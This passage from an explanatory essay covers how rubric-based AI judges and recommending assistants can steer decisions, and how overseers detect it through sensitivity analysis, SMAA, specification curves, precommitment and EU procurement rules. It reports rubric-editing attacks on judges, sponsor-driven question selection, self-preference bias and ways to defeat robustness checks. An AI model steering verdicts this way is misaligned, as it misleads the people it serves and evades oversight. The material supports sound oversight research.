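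The 84 to 89 percent isn't directly comparable with the much lower recall on RubricBench, because Zhu and Lazar asked only whether a model's rubric expressed the same underlying moral point. Their check may have been generous, since even Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny and old model, scored 81 percent. A longer list of considerations isn't necessarily better, because it gives an evaluator more to choose from.

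Experts in other fields also write imperfect rubrics. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports that the expert rubrics in one finance benchmark list many facts the question never asked for. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written example answers for HealthBench did not score highly on the benchmark's own expert rubrics. An auditor can use a human rubric to find criteria that a model may have missed, but a difference between the human's criteria and the model's is not in itself evidence of bias.

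### Changing only the rubric

A rubric can also pass the usual checks and then lead to wrong verdicts on other data. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) edited only the rubric and kept the judge and the answers fixed. Each test used two sets of human-labelled comparisons: a benchmark that a developer would use to check the rubric, and other data that the rubric would later be applied to.

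In the worst cases, editing the rubric slightly raised the judge's agreement with people on the benchmark but lowered it to little better than chance on the other data. For helpfulness, agreement rose from 72.8 to 73.2 percent on the benchmark and fell from 61.9 to 52.4 percent on the other data. For harmlessness, it rose from 68.6 to 70.6 percent on the benchmark and fell from 82.6 to 54.7 percent on the other data.

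The suppliers example shows how a check can miss this. Suppose the company tests its short list of four criteria against the full list on ten earlier purchases, in which all the bidders had equally good support and track records. Both lists would lead to the same choice every time, so the short list would pass. They would lead to different choices only in the present purchase, where support and track record put A ahead.

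Reading the rubrics didn't expose the problem either. In blind comparisons, two language models consistently preferred the edited rubrics to the originals, and human reviewers tended to as well. Ding and colleagues conclude that the edits changed how much the criteria counted without making the rubrics vague or confusing. In one example, the edited rubric emphasized brevity more, and the judge switched its preference from an informative answer to a minimal one.

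Ding and colleagues prepared the edited rubrics using only Qwen3-14B as the judge, but the rubrics also affected other judges. On the same harmlessness data, agreement fell from 82.2 to 60.5 percent for Gemma 3 27B and from 73.1 to 54.3 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

They then trained small models on the judge's verdicts. A separate judge compared models trained with the edited rubric against models trained with the original, so a 50 percent win rate would mean the two were equally good. The models trained with the edited rubric on the other data won 40.2 percent of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7 percent for harmlessness. Some of them gave answers that were too short, and others refused harmless requests.

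Training on benchmark comparisons alone also did damage, with win rates of 43.1 and 33.7 percent on benchmark questions, even though the judge had stayed as accurate as before on the benchmark. Judges with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. For example, suppose two judges are each wrong on 27 of 100 comparisons, but the first judge's errors are scattered while the second's all favour the shorter answer. A model trained by the second judge will learn to be brief.

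Ding and colleagues tried three countermeasures: giving the judge a few examples with correct verdicts, taking a majority vote among three judges, and requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark. The table shows by how many points the edited rubric still lowered agreement on the other data.

| Test data | No countermeasure | Examples | Three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
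| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The second benchmark helped most in three of the four tests but did not help in the fourth, where the loss was largest. A benchmark can detect a change in the criteria only if its comparisons depend on those criteria, so adding another one helps only if it covers what the first one missed.

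The researchers set out to cause these failures, so the numbers don't show how often ordinary editing has the same effect. Their comparison suggests that ordinary editing usually does less harm. When they edited a rubric only to do well on the benchmark, agreement on the other data fell by 1.5 points in the first test and rose by 2.4 in the third. The judges were also fairly small or old models. The study does show that a rubric can score well on the benchmark and look good to a reader, yet produce very poor verdicts on other data.

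### Choosing the question

An AI assistant can also influence the criteria by choosing what to ask the user. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with a simulated shopper who had hidden weights for three attributes and was choosing between two products. One model asked which of two attributes mattered more, the shopper answered honestly, and a second model recommended a product. The second model saw the products, the question and the answer, but not which product had a sponsor.

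Li compared three instructions to the model that asked the question. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful trade-off. The mild commercial one added that the platform would benefit from the sale of one product, but that the model should remain helpful. The third was an explicit instruction to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's.

The mild incentive had no effect. In each of the 40 test cases, the second model made the same choice as it did after a neutral question, and it recommended the sponsored product in 40 percent of them. The explicit instruction raised that figure to 70 percent, leaving the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. Another recommending model, given the same questions and answers, made the same choice as the second model every time.

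In one of Li's examples, an assistant recommending one of two pairs of headphones, X and Y, asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, but leaves out the attribute on which X is better. Someone who reads only the conversation therefore can't tell whether the recommendation was good.

| | Omitted attribute | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of X | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
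| Score of Y | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |
| First user's weights | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | |
| Second user's weights | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | |

Both users truthfully answer "comfort", because both care more about it than about battery life, and the assistant recommends Y to both. After a small deduction for the higher price, X is worth 0.760 to the first user and Y is worth 0.525, so the advice is bad. For the second user, X is worth 0.530 and Y is worth 0.801, so the advice is good. An auditor who reads the two conversations will find them identical.

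Li had a third model audit 20 of the conversations that followed the explicit instruction. It found the recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer in all 20, including five where the shopper lost noticeably by following the recommendation. But when Li separately asked it whether the question had covered the main trade-off, it flagged all 20.

Li also tested a *regret certificate*, which guarantees that a recommendation can't be much worse than the best choice. The user's answer rules out some weights, and the certificate considers the worst of those that remain:

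R(a) = max over θ of [max over a′ of U_θ(a′) − U_θ(a)]

Here θ is any set of weights consistent with the answer, a is the recommended action, a′ is any available action (including buying nothing), and U_θ is an action's value under those weights. Because these values are linear in the weights, checking the corners of the allowed region is enough. The recommendation gets a certificate if R is at most 0.05.

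In the headphones example, a user who prefers comfort to battery life might still put all the weight on the omitted attribute. X would then be worth 0.90 and Y about 0.37, so recommending Y could leave the user 0.53 worse off, and the recommendation gets no certificate. Suppose the assistant had instead compared comfort with the omitted attribute, and the first user had chosen the omitted attribute. Recommending X could then leave the user at most 0.0225 worse off, so that recommendation gets a certificate. The maximum loss occurs when the user cares about both attributes equally and about nothing else.

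Across the 40 cases, 34 recommendations received a certificate after a neutral question, but only 16 did after the explicit instruction. When the certificate failed, Li had the assistant ask a second, neutral question. This removed almost all the harm but left shoppers no better off than if the assistant had asked the neutral question first. The certificate also failed in 12 of the 16 cases where the sponsored product was the best choice.

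The test is small and artificial. Li invented the shoppers' weights and the formula for what a product was worth to them, and in every pair of products, one was strong on the first attribute and the other on the second. The only instruction that did harm told the model exactly what to leave out. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often real shopping assistants do this or how much real customers would lose, but they show that a recommender can treat the user's answer fairly and still give bad advice because someone else chose the question.

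### Biased scores under fixed criteria

Self-preference, the tendency of a model to judge its own answers too kindly, affects the scores rather than the choice of criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for it using rubrics that the judges could not change. When an answer had failed a criterion, they counted how often each judge wrongly passed it, then compared the judge's error rate on its own answers with its error rate on answers from unrelated models.

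In two of their tests, a program could check the criteria, so the correct verdict wasn't a matter of opinion. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges were more lenient towards their own answers on average, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. On programming tasks, where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's. GPT-5 judged 97 percent of all these criteria correctly, so the ratio compares two fairly rare mistakes. Allowing for task difficulty reduced the ratio to between 7 and 15.

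On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The two Llama judges, however, were harder on their own answers than on those of others. This test had no certain right answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges instead.

In the suppliers example, self-preference would be like scoring B's support at 9 points when its bid deserves 6. An auditor who checked the score against the bid would catch that mistake, but the same check would not reveal a skewed choice of criteria.

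A panel of judges also affects the two problems differently. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference. Judges from different families are less likely to favour the same answers, so their errors partly cancel out. In Ding and colleagues' tests, a vote among three judges recovered at most 3.7 points, probably because all three applied the same edited rubric.

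A model that writes the rubric and also grades its own answers could favor itself in both steps. Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about following instructions. If such a model wrote more criteria about communication, its generous scores on them would count for more in its total. Their experiment kept the criteria fixed, so it doesn't show whether models would write more of these criteria.

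## Testing whether a verdict survives other criteria and weights

Sensitivity analysis means recalculating a result with different inputs to see whether it changes. For a comparison like the one between the three suppliers, an overseer needs only the table of scores, so the checks take almost no effort even when a language model produced the scores. They work only if the verdict follows from the totals. A judge that outputs its preference separately, as Amazon's does, would have to repeat the whole comparison.

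### Removing one criterion

The simplest check is to leave out each criterion in turn and add up the remaining scores. A second check, which the last column of the table is for, is to change a criterion's weight instead of removing it.

| Criterion | Totals without it (A, B, C) | Winner without it | B beats A if its weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 33, 34, 30 | B | below 0.0625 |
| Delivery time | 34, 33, 31 | A | (no such weight) |
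| Security | 35, 30, 29 | A | above 0.25 |
| Ease of use | 36, 31, 30 | A | above 0.25 |
| Support | 34, 33, 30 | A | (no such weight) |
| Track record | 33, 34, 30 | B | below 0.0625 |

A's win depends on both price and track record, because its 3-point lead on each is larger than its overall lead of 2. An overseer who learns this knows which scores to check most carefully and which criteria need the best justification.

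An evaluator can easily defeat this check by splitting a criterion. Suppose an evaluator that favours B divides security into data protection, access control and incident response, and gives each supplier its old security score on all three. B now leads 57 to 53, and it stays ahead whichever one of the eight criteria the overseer removes. The overseer would have to remove at least two of the four criteria on which B is stronger to put A back in front. An overseer should therefore test removing whole groups of related criteria as well as single ones.

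Criteria on different themes can also be correlated. Each of the three suppliers happens to score the same on price as on track record, so track record still separates them in the same way after price is removed. Correlations like this make it hard to tell how much any one criterion matters. *Ratings and Rankings*, a study of indices that rank countries and universities, found that correlations between indicators usually prevented developers from giving each indicator its stated importance, whatever weights they chose.

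### Finding the weight that changes the winner

Removing a criterion shows what happens at a weight of zero, but a buyer may want to know how much a weight would have to move. Let w be the weight of one criterion, and let the other five share the rest equally. If A leads B by d points on that criterion and by an average of D points on the others, then

V(A) − V(B) = (1 − w)D + wd

The two suppliers tie when this equals zero, at w = D/(D − d). For security, d is −3 and D is 1, so the threshold is 0.25. Security's weight is 0.167 under equal weights, and B wins if it rises above 0.25.

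With a threshold, the company can ask whether security's weight should be above or below a quarter, instead of arguing about whether the weights are fair. It may be sure of the answer even if it doesn't know the exact weight. Delivery time and support have no threshold, so the company need not spend time arguing about those weights individually.

The thresholds make the verdict look sturdier than it is, because each comes from changing one weight while the others stay equal to each other. Security's weight has to rise by half before B wins. But if the company raises the weights of security and ease of use by 1/36 each (about 2.8 percentage points) and lowers those of price and track record by the same amount, A and B tie. Any larger shift of that kind puts B ahead. A buyer could hardly notice such small changes, let alone defend one set of weights against the other.

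### Varying all the weights at once

Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, proposed stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), a method for groups whose members need not state their weights. It considers every possible weighting and identifies those that would make each option the winner. An option's *acceptability index* is the share of admissible weightings under which it comes first.

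A computer estimates this share by drawing weights at random. To draw six weights uniformly, it can cut a line from 0 to 1 at five random points and use the lengths of the six pieces. It then works out the winner under those weights and repeats the process thousands of times. With 10,000 draws, the estimate for A would usually be within about one percentage point of the true share.

The suppliers example is small enough to solve exactly. Let x be the combined weight of price and track record, y that of delivery time and support, and z that of security and ease of use. B beats A when 3z is greater than 3x + y. If the six weights are uniform, the density of x, y and z is 120xyz, and integrating it over the region where B wins gives 45/128, or 35.2 percent. Lahdelma and Salminen (2001), in *SMAA-2*, extended the method from first place to the whole ranking, which gives these shares:

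| Supplier | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.8% | 28.7% | 6.5% |
| B | 35.2% | 49.1% | 15.7% |
| C | 0% | 22.2% | 77.8% |

SMAA also reports an option's *central weights*, the average of all the weightings under which it wins. For B these are 26 percent each on security and ease of use, 14 percent each on delivery time and support, and 10 percent each on price and track record. For A they are 20 percent each on price and track record, 18 percent each on delivery time and support, and 11 percent each on security and ease of use. Managers who can't agree on weights may still recognise one of these profiles as closer to their priorities.

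SMAA can also draw the scores at random, which helps when they are estimates. Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, describes using it with the elevator maker KONE to choose an elevator system for a high-rise building. The analysis cut ten candidate systems to four, one of which was clearly the best compromise. Tervonen regards an option as inefficient if its first-place share is near zero, for example below 5 percent. He stresses, however, that SMAA's indices give decision makers insight into a problem rather than a definite answer.

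A's 64.8 percent, like the count of criteria sets, isn't the probability that A is the better supplier. If the company cares mostly about security, B is better for it, no matter how many hypothetical buyers would prefer A.

### Using what the buyer does know

Most buyers can say something about their priorities, and *robust ordinal regression* uses these statements without turning them into exact weights. It keeps every value function (a way of scoring and weighting the criteria) that is consistent with the statements. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) defines two relations using these functions. One option is *possibly preferred* to another if it is at least as good under at least one of the functions, and *necessarily preferred* if it is at least as good under all of them.

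The full method can also vary the criteria's scales, but when the scores are fixed, as in the suppliers example, only the weights vary. At first, A and B are each possibly preferred to the other. C is possibly preferred to A, because it beats A if security carries all the weight, and possibly preferred to B, because it beats B if price does. But no weighting puts C ahead of both, so an overseer who looks only at pairs could overrate C's chances.

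Suppose the company says that an extra point on price is worth at least as much as one on security, and that an extra point on track record is worth at least as much as one on ease of use. A's 3-point leads then always make up for B's, and A is also ahead on the other two criteria. A is therefore necessarily preferred to B, even though the company has not specified any weights.

SMAA can use the same statements by drawing only weightings that agree with them. C's share remains zero in every row of this table.

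| What the company has said | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| Every criterion has a weight of at least 10 percent | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Price counts at least as much as security | 85.9% | 14.1% |
| Price counts at least as much as security, and track record at least as much as ease of use | 100% | 0% |
| Security counts at least as much as price | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Security counts at least as much as price, and ease of use at least as much as track record | 15.6% | 84.4% |

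More complicated statements make exact answers impractical, and drawing suitable weights takes more care. *Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation for simulation-based multiple criteria decision analysis* (2013) gives a way to sample weights uniformly from any region defined by linear constraints. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) combines this kind of sampling with robust ordinal regression, so a buyer learns which results are possible and how often each occurs.

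In a simulation experiment, *Modelling uncertainty in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* compared SMAA rankings based on partial information with rankings from a fully specified model. It found that the SMAA rankings were fairly accurate with limited information about preferences.

Whoever picks the questions can influence the result. For example, a company might put security slightly ahead of price and weight everything else about equally. It is still better off with A, but if an evaluator asks only about security and price, the company's honest answer gives B the larger share. Li's simulated shopping assistant did the same kind of harm by choosing what to ask. The regret certificate is one way to catch this. An overseer can also look at the statements that would move the shares most and check that the evaluator asked about them.

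### How auditors test country rankings

The largest body of practice comes from composite indicators, which combine many statistics into one number to rank countries or universities. Most are additive models, and their builders have long known how much the results depend on their choices. A report from KEI, a European research project on indicators of the knowledge economy, warns that subjective choices, including which indicators to select, "can be used to manipulate the results".

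The World Intellectual Property Organization's Global Innovation Index is a well-documented case. Its 2025 edition ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators, grouped into seven pillars. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues tested the ranking for the European Commission's research centre in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (2025), using an approach that Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola set out in 2005.

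They recalculated the ranking 5,000 times. Half of the index measures inputs to innovation and half measures outputs. Each run drew new weights for the pillars within each half, between 10 and 30 percent for each of the five input pillars and between 40 and 60 percent for each of the two output pillars. Each run also used one of three ways to handle missing data, and either an ordinary or a geometric average. A geometric average multiplies scores instead of adding them, so a high score makes up less easily for a low one.

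For each economy, the audit reports the range of ranks that covers 90 percent of the runs. Every published rank fell inside its range. The range was less than 10 places wide for 85 of the 139 economies and more than 20 places wide for seven, including Brunei Darussalam, which ranked 88th with a range 33 places wide. The auditors advise readers to treat those seven ranks with caution, and to check the ranges before concluding that an economy has risen or fallen since the previous year.

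This is much better evidence than a bare ranking, but it doesn't test the choice of indicators, which matters most for steering. The audit lists that choice among seven kinds of assumption that affect the ranks. The simulation varies only three of the seven: the pillar weights, the treatment of missing data and the averaging formula. All 5,000 runs use the same 78 indicators, so a narrow range shows only that an economy's rank is stable for that list.

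The auditors did examine the indicators separately, and one new indicator worried them. The 2025 edition had replaced a measure of how many firms offer formal training with the "youth demographic dividend", which favours countries with young populations. Its correlation with the overall index was −0.76, so economies that did well on it tended to do badly overall. The auditors noted that it in effect gave African countries a bonus. They accepted that it might capture future potential, but recommended showing it as context instead of counting it in the scores.

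The index's developers also removed a measure of online participation in government to avoid counting it twice. It already made up 35 percent of another indicator, so keeping both would have given it extra weight, as splitting a criterion does.

WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) makes another change of this kind, adding an indicator of foreign investment in new research and high-technology facilities. Nothing suggests that WIPO chose any of these indicators to help a particular country, but to test for that, an auditor would need to simulate different lists of indicators as well as different weights. KEI partly did this by varying the weighting scheme and leaving out an indicator in the same set of simulations. It then used the Sobol' method to estimate how much of the variation in the results came from each choice.

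### Specification curves

Statisticians face a similar problem. They have to decide which observations to exclude, which variables to control for and how to measure the outcome, and a researcher can try several combinations and report the one with the most striking result. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, describe such decisions as "simultaneously defensible, arbitrary, and motivated", a description that would also fit the company's list of four criteria.

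Their remedy, specification curve analysis, has three steps. The researcher first lists all the specifications, or combinations of analytic choices, that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. The researcher then runs them all and plots the results in order of size, marking the choices behind each result to show which ones matter. Finally, the researcher runs a statistical test on all the results together. Multiverse analysis also runs every reasonable combination. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, the two methods differ mainly in how they display the results and in the use of formal tests.

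*Specification curve analysis* (2020) applied the method to three findings from two papers. One paper studied discrimination against people with distinctively Black names, and the other studied whether hurricanes with female names have different effects from those with male names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

The same approach works for the suppliers. Suppose the overseer considers three choices: whether to use all six criteria or only the short list of four, whether to split security in two, and whether to rescale the scores so that the best bid on each criterion gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Combining these choices gives eight specifications.

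| Criteria | Security | Original scores | Stretched scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | One criterion | A by 2 | A by 1.5 |
| All six | Split in two | B by 1 | A by 0.5 |
| Short list | One criterion | B by 2 | B by 0.5 |
| Short list | Split in two | B by 5 | B by 1.5 |

B wins five of the eight, including all four that use the short list, while A wins three of the four that use the full one. The choice of list affects the result most, so the overseer should first ask why the short list omits support and track record. The other two choices change the winner only on the full list, and only in combination.

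The count depends on which specifications the overseer lists. Splitting security and giving both halves full weight is unjustified unless the company decided that security should count double. Without the four specifications that do this, A and B win two each. An evaluator that drew up the list could tilt the count by including many variations that favour B, so the conditions in the first step deserve as much attention as the results.

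The statistical test in the last step doesn't apply to a purchase. In research, it checks whether the whole set of results could be due to chance in the sample. The company is choosing which of three bids suits it best, not estimating anything from a sample.

### Honest verdicts that fail and steered ones that pass

All these checks measure how sensitive a verdict is to the criteria and weights, not whether anyone steered it. A's win on the full list of six criteria fails the removal test, although the company drew up that list without favouring A. When the options are close, even an honest evaluator will produce fragile verdicts.

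A fragile verdict matters more when the totals are close despite large differences on individual criteria. If two bids differ by no more than a point on any criterion, the company can't lose more than a point by picking the wrong one, whatever its weights. A and B have totals almost as close, but they differ by 3 points on four criteria. A company that cares only about security would lose 3 points by choosing A. So it is worth finding out more about the company's priorities when choosing between A and B, but hardly worth it for two nearly identical bids.

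A steered verdict can also pass every check. If an evaluator keeps only the four criteria on which A beats both rivals, A still comes first when any criterion is removed, when any single weight is changed, and under 100 percent of weightings. Dropping more of the criteria that favor a rival makes the verdict look more robust, so an overseer who rewards robustness without checking the criteria would give the evaluator a reason to drop them.

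### Uniform weights are an assumption

SMAA's uniform distribution of weights favours no criterion, but it assumes that every weighting is equally plausible. With six criteria, nearly 19 percent of the weightings put more than half of the total weight on a single criterion, which few companies would do. Requiring at least 10 percent for each criterion, as in the earlier table, removes those cases and raises A's share from 64.8 to 80.2 percent. The tighter the range around equal weights, the closer A's share gets to 100 percent. An evaluator that wanted A to look safe could therefore choose a narrow range and call it realistic.

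The results from uniform weights also depend on how the evaluator has divided the criteria. If the evaluator splits security into two criteria with the same scores, and the computer draws seven weights instead of six, B's share rises from 35.2 to 55.4 percent. Each of the seven criteria gets the same weight on average, so an analysis meant to test the effect of weights gives security as a whole twice as much weight as price. Drawing one weight for each theme and then dividing it among the theme's criteria avoids this double weighting, provided that someone other than the evaluator decides what counts as a theme.

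Scaling has a similar effect. Rescaling the original six scores to run from the worst bid to the best lowers B's share from 35.2 to 23.6 percent, although the bids themselves are unchanged. Tervonen warns against arbitrary scaling for this reason.

Researchers who use SMAA know that the distribution is a choice. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) treats it as part of the preference information. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applies SMAA to country rankings of AI development, describes uniform weights as the option when there is no information at all.

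Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, deliberately give more weight to simulated rankings in which protected groups are fairly represented near the top. In their experiments, this improved those groups' positions. They state the adjustment openly, and an organisation may have good reasons to want it. But an evaluator could use the same technique to give more weight to simulations that favour B, and readers couldn't tell from the resulting shares.

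### What the overseer has to supply

Reweighting can't restore a criterion that is missing from the table. If the evaluator drops support and track record before the overseer sees anything, every removal test, threshold and simulation uses only the four remaining criteria. Removing one of those may show that B's lead is fragile, but it won't reveal that the evaluator left out two criteria on which A is stronger.

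An evaluator that can add criteria has even more power. Suppose it is steering toward C, which cannot win under any weighting of the original six criteria, and it adds two more, a local office and local engineers. On each, A scores 4, B scores 6 and C scores 10. C now leads with 56 points to B's 51 and A's 49. It keeps its lead no matter which single criterion the overseer removes, and it comes first under 65.3 percent of uniform weightings, slightly more than A did on the original list.

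The overseer therefore needs some information that the evaluator does not control. The most important is a list of candidate criteria from another source, such as the company's earlier purchases or the staff who will use the product. This list may have gaps too, but it would show that the evaluator added the two local criteria and prompt someone to ask why. The overseer also needs to know which criteria belong to the same theme, where each scale begins and ends, and what limits the company itself would place on the weights.

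In C's case, one such limit would be enough. If all the local-presence criteria share one weight, and the original six criteria divide the rest equally, C wins only when that shared weight exceeds 12.2 percent of the total. A company that needs engineers on site might well accept that much weight, but one that doesn't could set the limit at 5 percent, and A would win.

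## Fixing the criteria before the options are seen

An evaluator that settles its criteria before the bids arrive cannot choose them to suit a bid it has read. Committing to criteria in advance removed the discrimination in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment, and RubricBench's annotators had to write their criteria without seeing the answers. Commitment also makes oversight easier, because anyone with a dated document can check whether the criteria came first.

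### Drawing up a commitment

Suppose the company is about to invite bids. The people who will use the product write the criteria, with help from someone in purchasing. They may know what the product is for, what went wrong with the last one and roughly what the market offers, but not who is bidding or on what terms. Someone else, or a language model, scores the bids later.

An evaluator can still steer the verdict after the list of criteria is fixed. If it had to use the six original criteria with equal weights but could turn the scores into passes and fails, it could make B win by setting the pass mark at 9. The document therefore has to specify the wording of each criterion, its division into parts, both ends of its scale, its weight, any minimum scores and the formula for the total. If a language model does the scoring, the document should also include the model's version and instructions.

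The company then dates the document and leaves a copy with someone outside the team before anyone opens a bid. Publishing it also lets bidders prepare for the criteria and object if the company departs from them. If the company fears that bidders will exploit the details, it can keep the copy sealed until it has made its choice. Either way, there must be only one version. A language model can write twenty rubrics in a few minutes, and an evaluator that deposits all twenty can still pick the most convenient one after seeing the bids.

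The document should also explain how to change the criteria. One workable rule is that whoever wants a change gives a written reason, and someone who hasn't seen the bids decides. If they approve it, the company tells every bidder, gives them time to revise their bids, and reports the result under both the old criteria and the new ones.

### What European public buyers must announce

Public buyers have the most developed rules of this kind, partly because losing bidders can take them to court. Article 67 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) lets a public authority compare bids on price or cost together with criteria such as quality, delivery and after-sales service. The criteria must relate to the subject of the contract and must not give the authority an "unrestricted freedom of choice". The authority must also state each criterion's weight in the procurement documents.

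Article 67 and the case law set different deadlines for different parts of the comparison.

| What the authority decides | When it must decide | Must it tell bidders in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and sub-criteria | Before inviting bids | Yes |
| Weights of the criteria | Before inviting bids | Yes, as figures or ranges, or as an order of importance if weighting is impossible |
| Weights of sub-criteria within a published criterion | Sometimes after the deadline for bids | No, if the late decision meets three conditions |
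| Method of scoring | Normally before opening the bids | No, but it must not alter the criteria or their weights |

Ranges and orders of importance leave the authority some freedom to choose the final weights. If the company announced that security would count for 10 to 20 percent and the other five criteria would share the rest equally, A would win at any weight in that range. If the range were 10 to 30 percent, B would win at weights above 25 percent, so the evaluator could choose the winner after reading the bids.

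An order of importance can leave even more room. Both of these weightings respect the same announced order, but they produce different winners.

| Criterion, in announced order | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 20% | 40% |
| Price | 18% | 20% |
| Ease of use | 17% | 15% |
| Track record | 16% | 10% |
| Delivery time | 15% | 8% |
| Support | 14% | 7% |
| Total for A | 6.80 | 6.60 |
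| Total for B | 6.60 | 7.20 |

The European Court of Justice decided a similar case, *Lianakis & Ors* (2008), under an earlier directive. In 2004 the Greek town of Alexandroupolis invited bids for a land register and town plan with a budget of 461,737 euros. It announced three criteria in order of priority: experience, staff and equipment, and the ability to finish on time. After thirteen consultancies had replied, the town's committee set weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent and decided how to score each criterion. Projects worth up to 500,000 euros earned no points for experience, while projects worth over 12 million earned the full 60.

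The winner got 78 points, and the next two consortia got 72 and 70. Both losing consortia argued that the winner won because of the late weights and sub-criteria. The Court ruled that an authority cannot apply weights or sub-criteria that it has not told bidders about beforehand, so it didn't have to decide whether the consortia were right.

The Court distinguished an earlier case in which the authority had published the criteria, their weights and the sub-criteria, and had later set only the sub-criteria's weights. Setting those weights late is lawful provided that the decision does not alter the published criteria, contains nothing that could have changed how bidders prepared their bids, and does not rest on matters likely to discriminate against one of them.

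The same judgment also restricts which criteria may be used to rank bids. The Court held that an authority should use experience and staffing to decide who may compete, not to rank the bids, because they show whether a firm is fit to do the work. If the supplier company were a public authority bound by that ruling, it would have to make track record an entry requirement instead of scoring it, and B would then beat A by 34 to 33. Article 67 has since relaxed the rule for the experience of staff assigned to a contract, where their quality can significantly affect the work.

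### Scoring methods and late changes

In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), the European Court of Justice considered whether an authority must also publish its scoring method. The Flemish Region had invited bids for a housing survey, with quality and price counting for 50 points each. Its committee rated the quality of each bid as high, satisfactory or low, then looked at the prices. Three of the four bids were rated "high", and the cheapest of those three won.

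The Court held that the region did not have to announce this scale, because a committee needs some leeway in organising its work. But to avoid favouritism, an authority must settle its method before it opens the bids, unless it can show that this was impossible. The method must also preserve the published weights, and the Court doubted that this one did. Three bids that differed in quality would all be rated "high", so price could decide between them even though the region had promised to give quality and price equal weight. The Court left it to the Belgian court to check whether that had happened.

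An authority has similar freedom in choosing a price formula. The Belgian court pointed out that an authority might score prices in proportion to the lowest, or give the lowest price full marks and the highest none, and place the others in between. The first formula puts the winner, Ipsos, 3.4 points ahead of Dimarso on the Flemish bids' prices for the basic survey, and the second puts it 25.5 points ahead. Dimarso could have closed the first gap with a slightly better mark for quality, but closing the second would have taken more than half of all the quality points. An authority that picks its formula after reading the prices can therefore decide how much they matter without changing the 50 points it announced for price.

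Even a small late change can be unlawful. In *European Commission v Ireland* (2010), the European Court of Justice considered a contract for interpreters and translators. After the evaluators had received a set of weights and begun reading the bids individually, one of them proposed a change. At its first meeting, the committee moved five percentage points from qualifications and experience to the suitability of the proposed arrangements. Ireland argued that the same firm would have won anyway. The Court still found a breach, saying that nobody had to prove the change was discriminatory, only that it might have been when the committee made it.

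This rule is stricter than a test for steering, since it also applies to honest committees that improve their weights after a first look at the bids. But it lets a court decide without guessing at motives. Ireland had first set its weights after the deadline for bids, however, and the Court allowed this because the duty to publish weights did not cover translation contracts and there was no evidence that anyone had opened the bids by then.

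### Criteria written for one bidder

Fixing the criteria early doesn't help if the person writing them already knows the options. Suppose B is the current supplier, and the manager who writes the criteria has used its product for years. Before inviting any bids, the manager announces a minimum security score of 8. B scores 9, C scores 7 and A scores 6, so only B qualifies. B will win even if the company publishes this requirement, applies it strictly and scores every bid correctly.

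Procurement officials call such requirements tailored or rigged specifications. Article 18 of the directive forbids an authority to design a purchase "with the intention of unduly favouring or disadvantaging certain economic operators". Intentions are hard to prove, so OLAF's *Fraud in Public Procurement* (2017), a handbook from the EU's anti-fraud office and experts from its member states, lists warning signs that an auditor can look for instead:

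- The specifications are unusually detailed and seem to describe the winner's product, or they name a brand.
- They are much narrower or broader than in earlier purchases.
- A bidder helped to write them.
- Bidders must meet requirements out of proportion to the contract, such as annual sales of 10 million euros for a job worth 50,000.
- The delivery time is so short that only nearby firms could meet it.
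- Other bidders complain, or only one or a few of the firms invited respond.

OLAF stresses that a warning sign justifies a closer look but does not show that fraud has occurred. A hospital, for example, may need a very detailed specification because its equipment is unusual.

In one of the handbook's cases, an authority hired a company to write the specification for a computing contract. Seventeen potential bidders consulted the documents, but only one bid. That bidder won, and investigators found that it had earlier paid the chairman of the company that wrote the specification. In another case, experts chosen through a car association wrote the specification for a purchase of cars and then evaluated the bids. Nearly all the association's members also worked for car dealers. Officials could not prove a conflict of interest, but they could prove that one of the seven parts of the specification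 was discriminatory. An auditor may therefore be able to show that a requirement is unjustified without knowing why someone wrote it.

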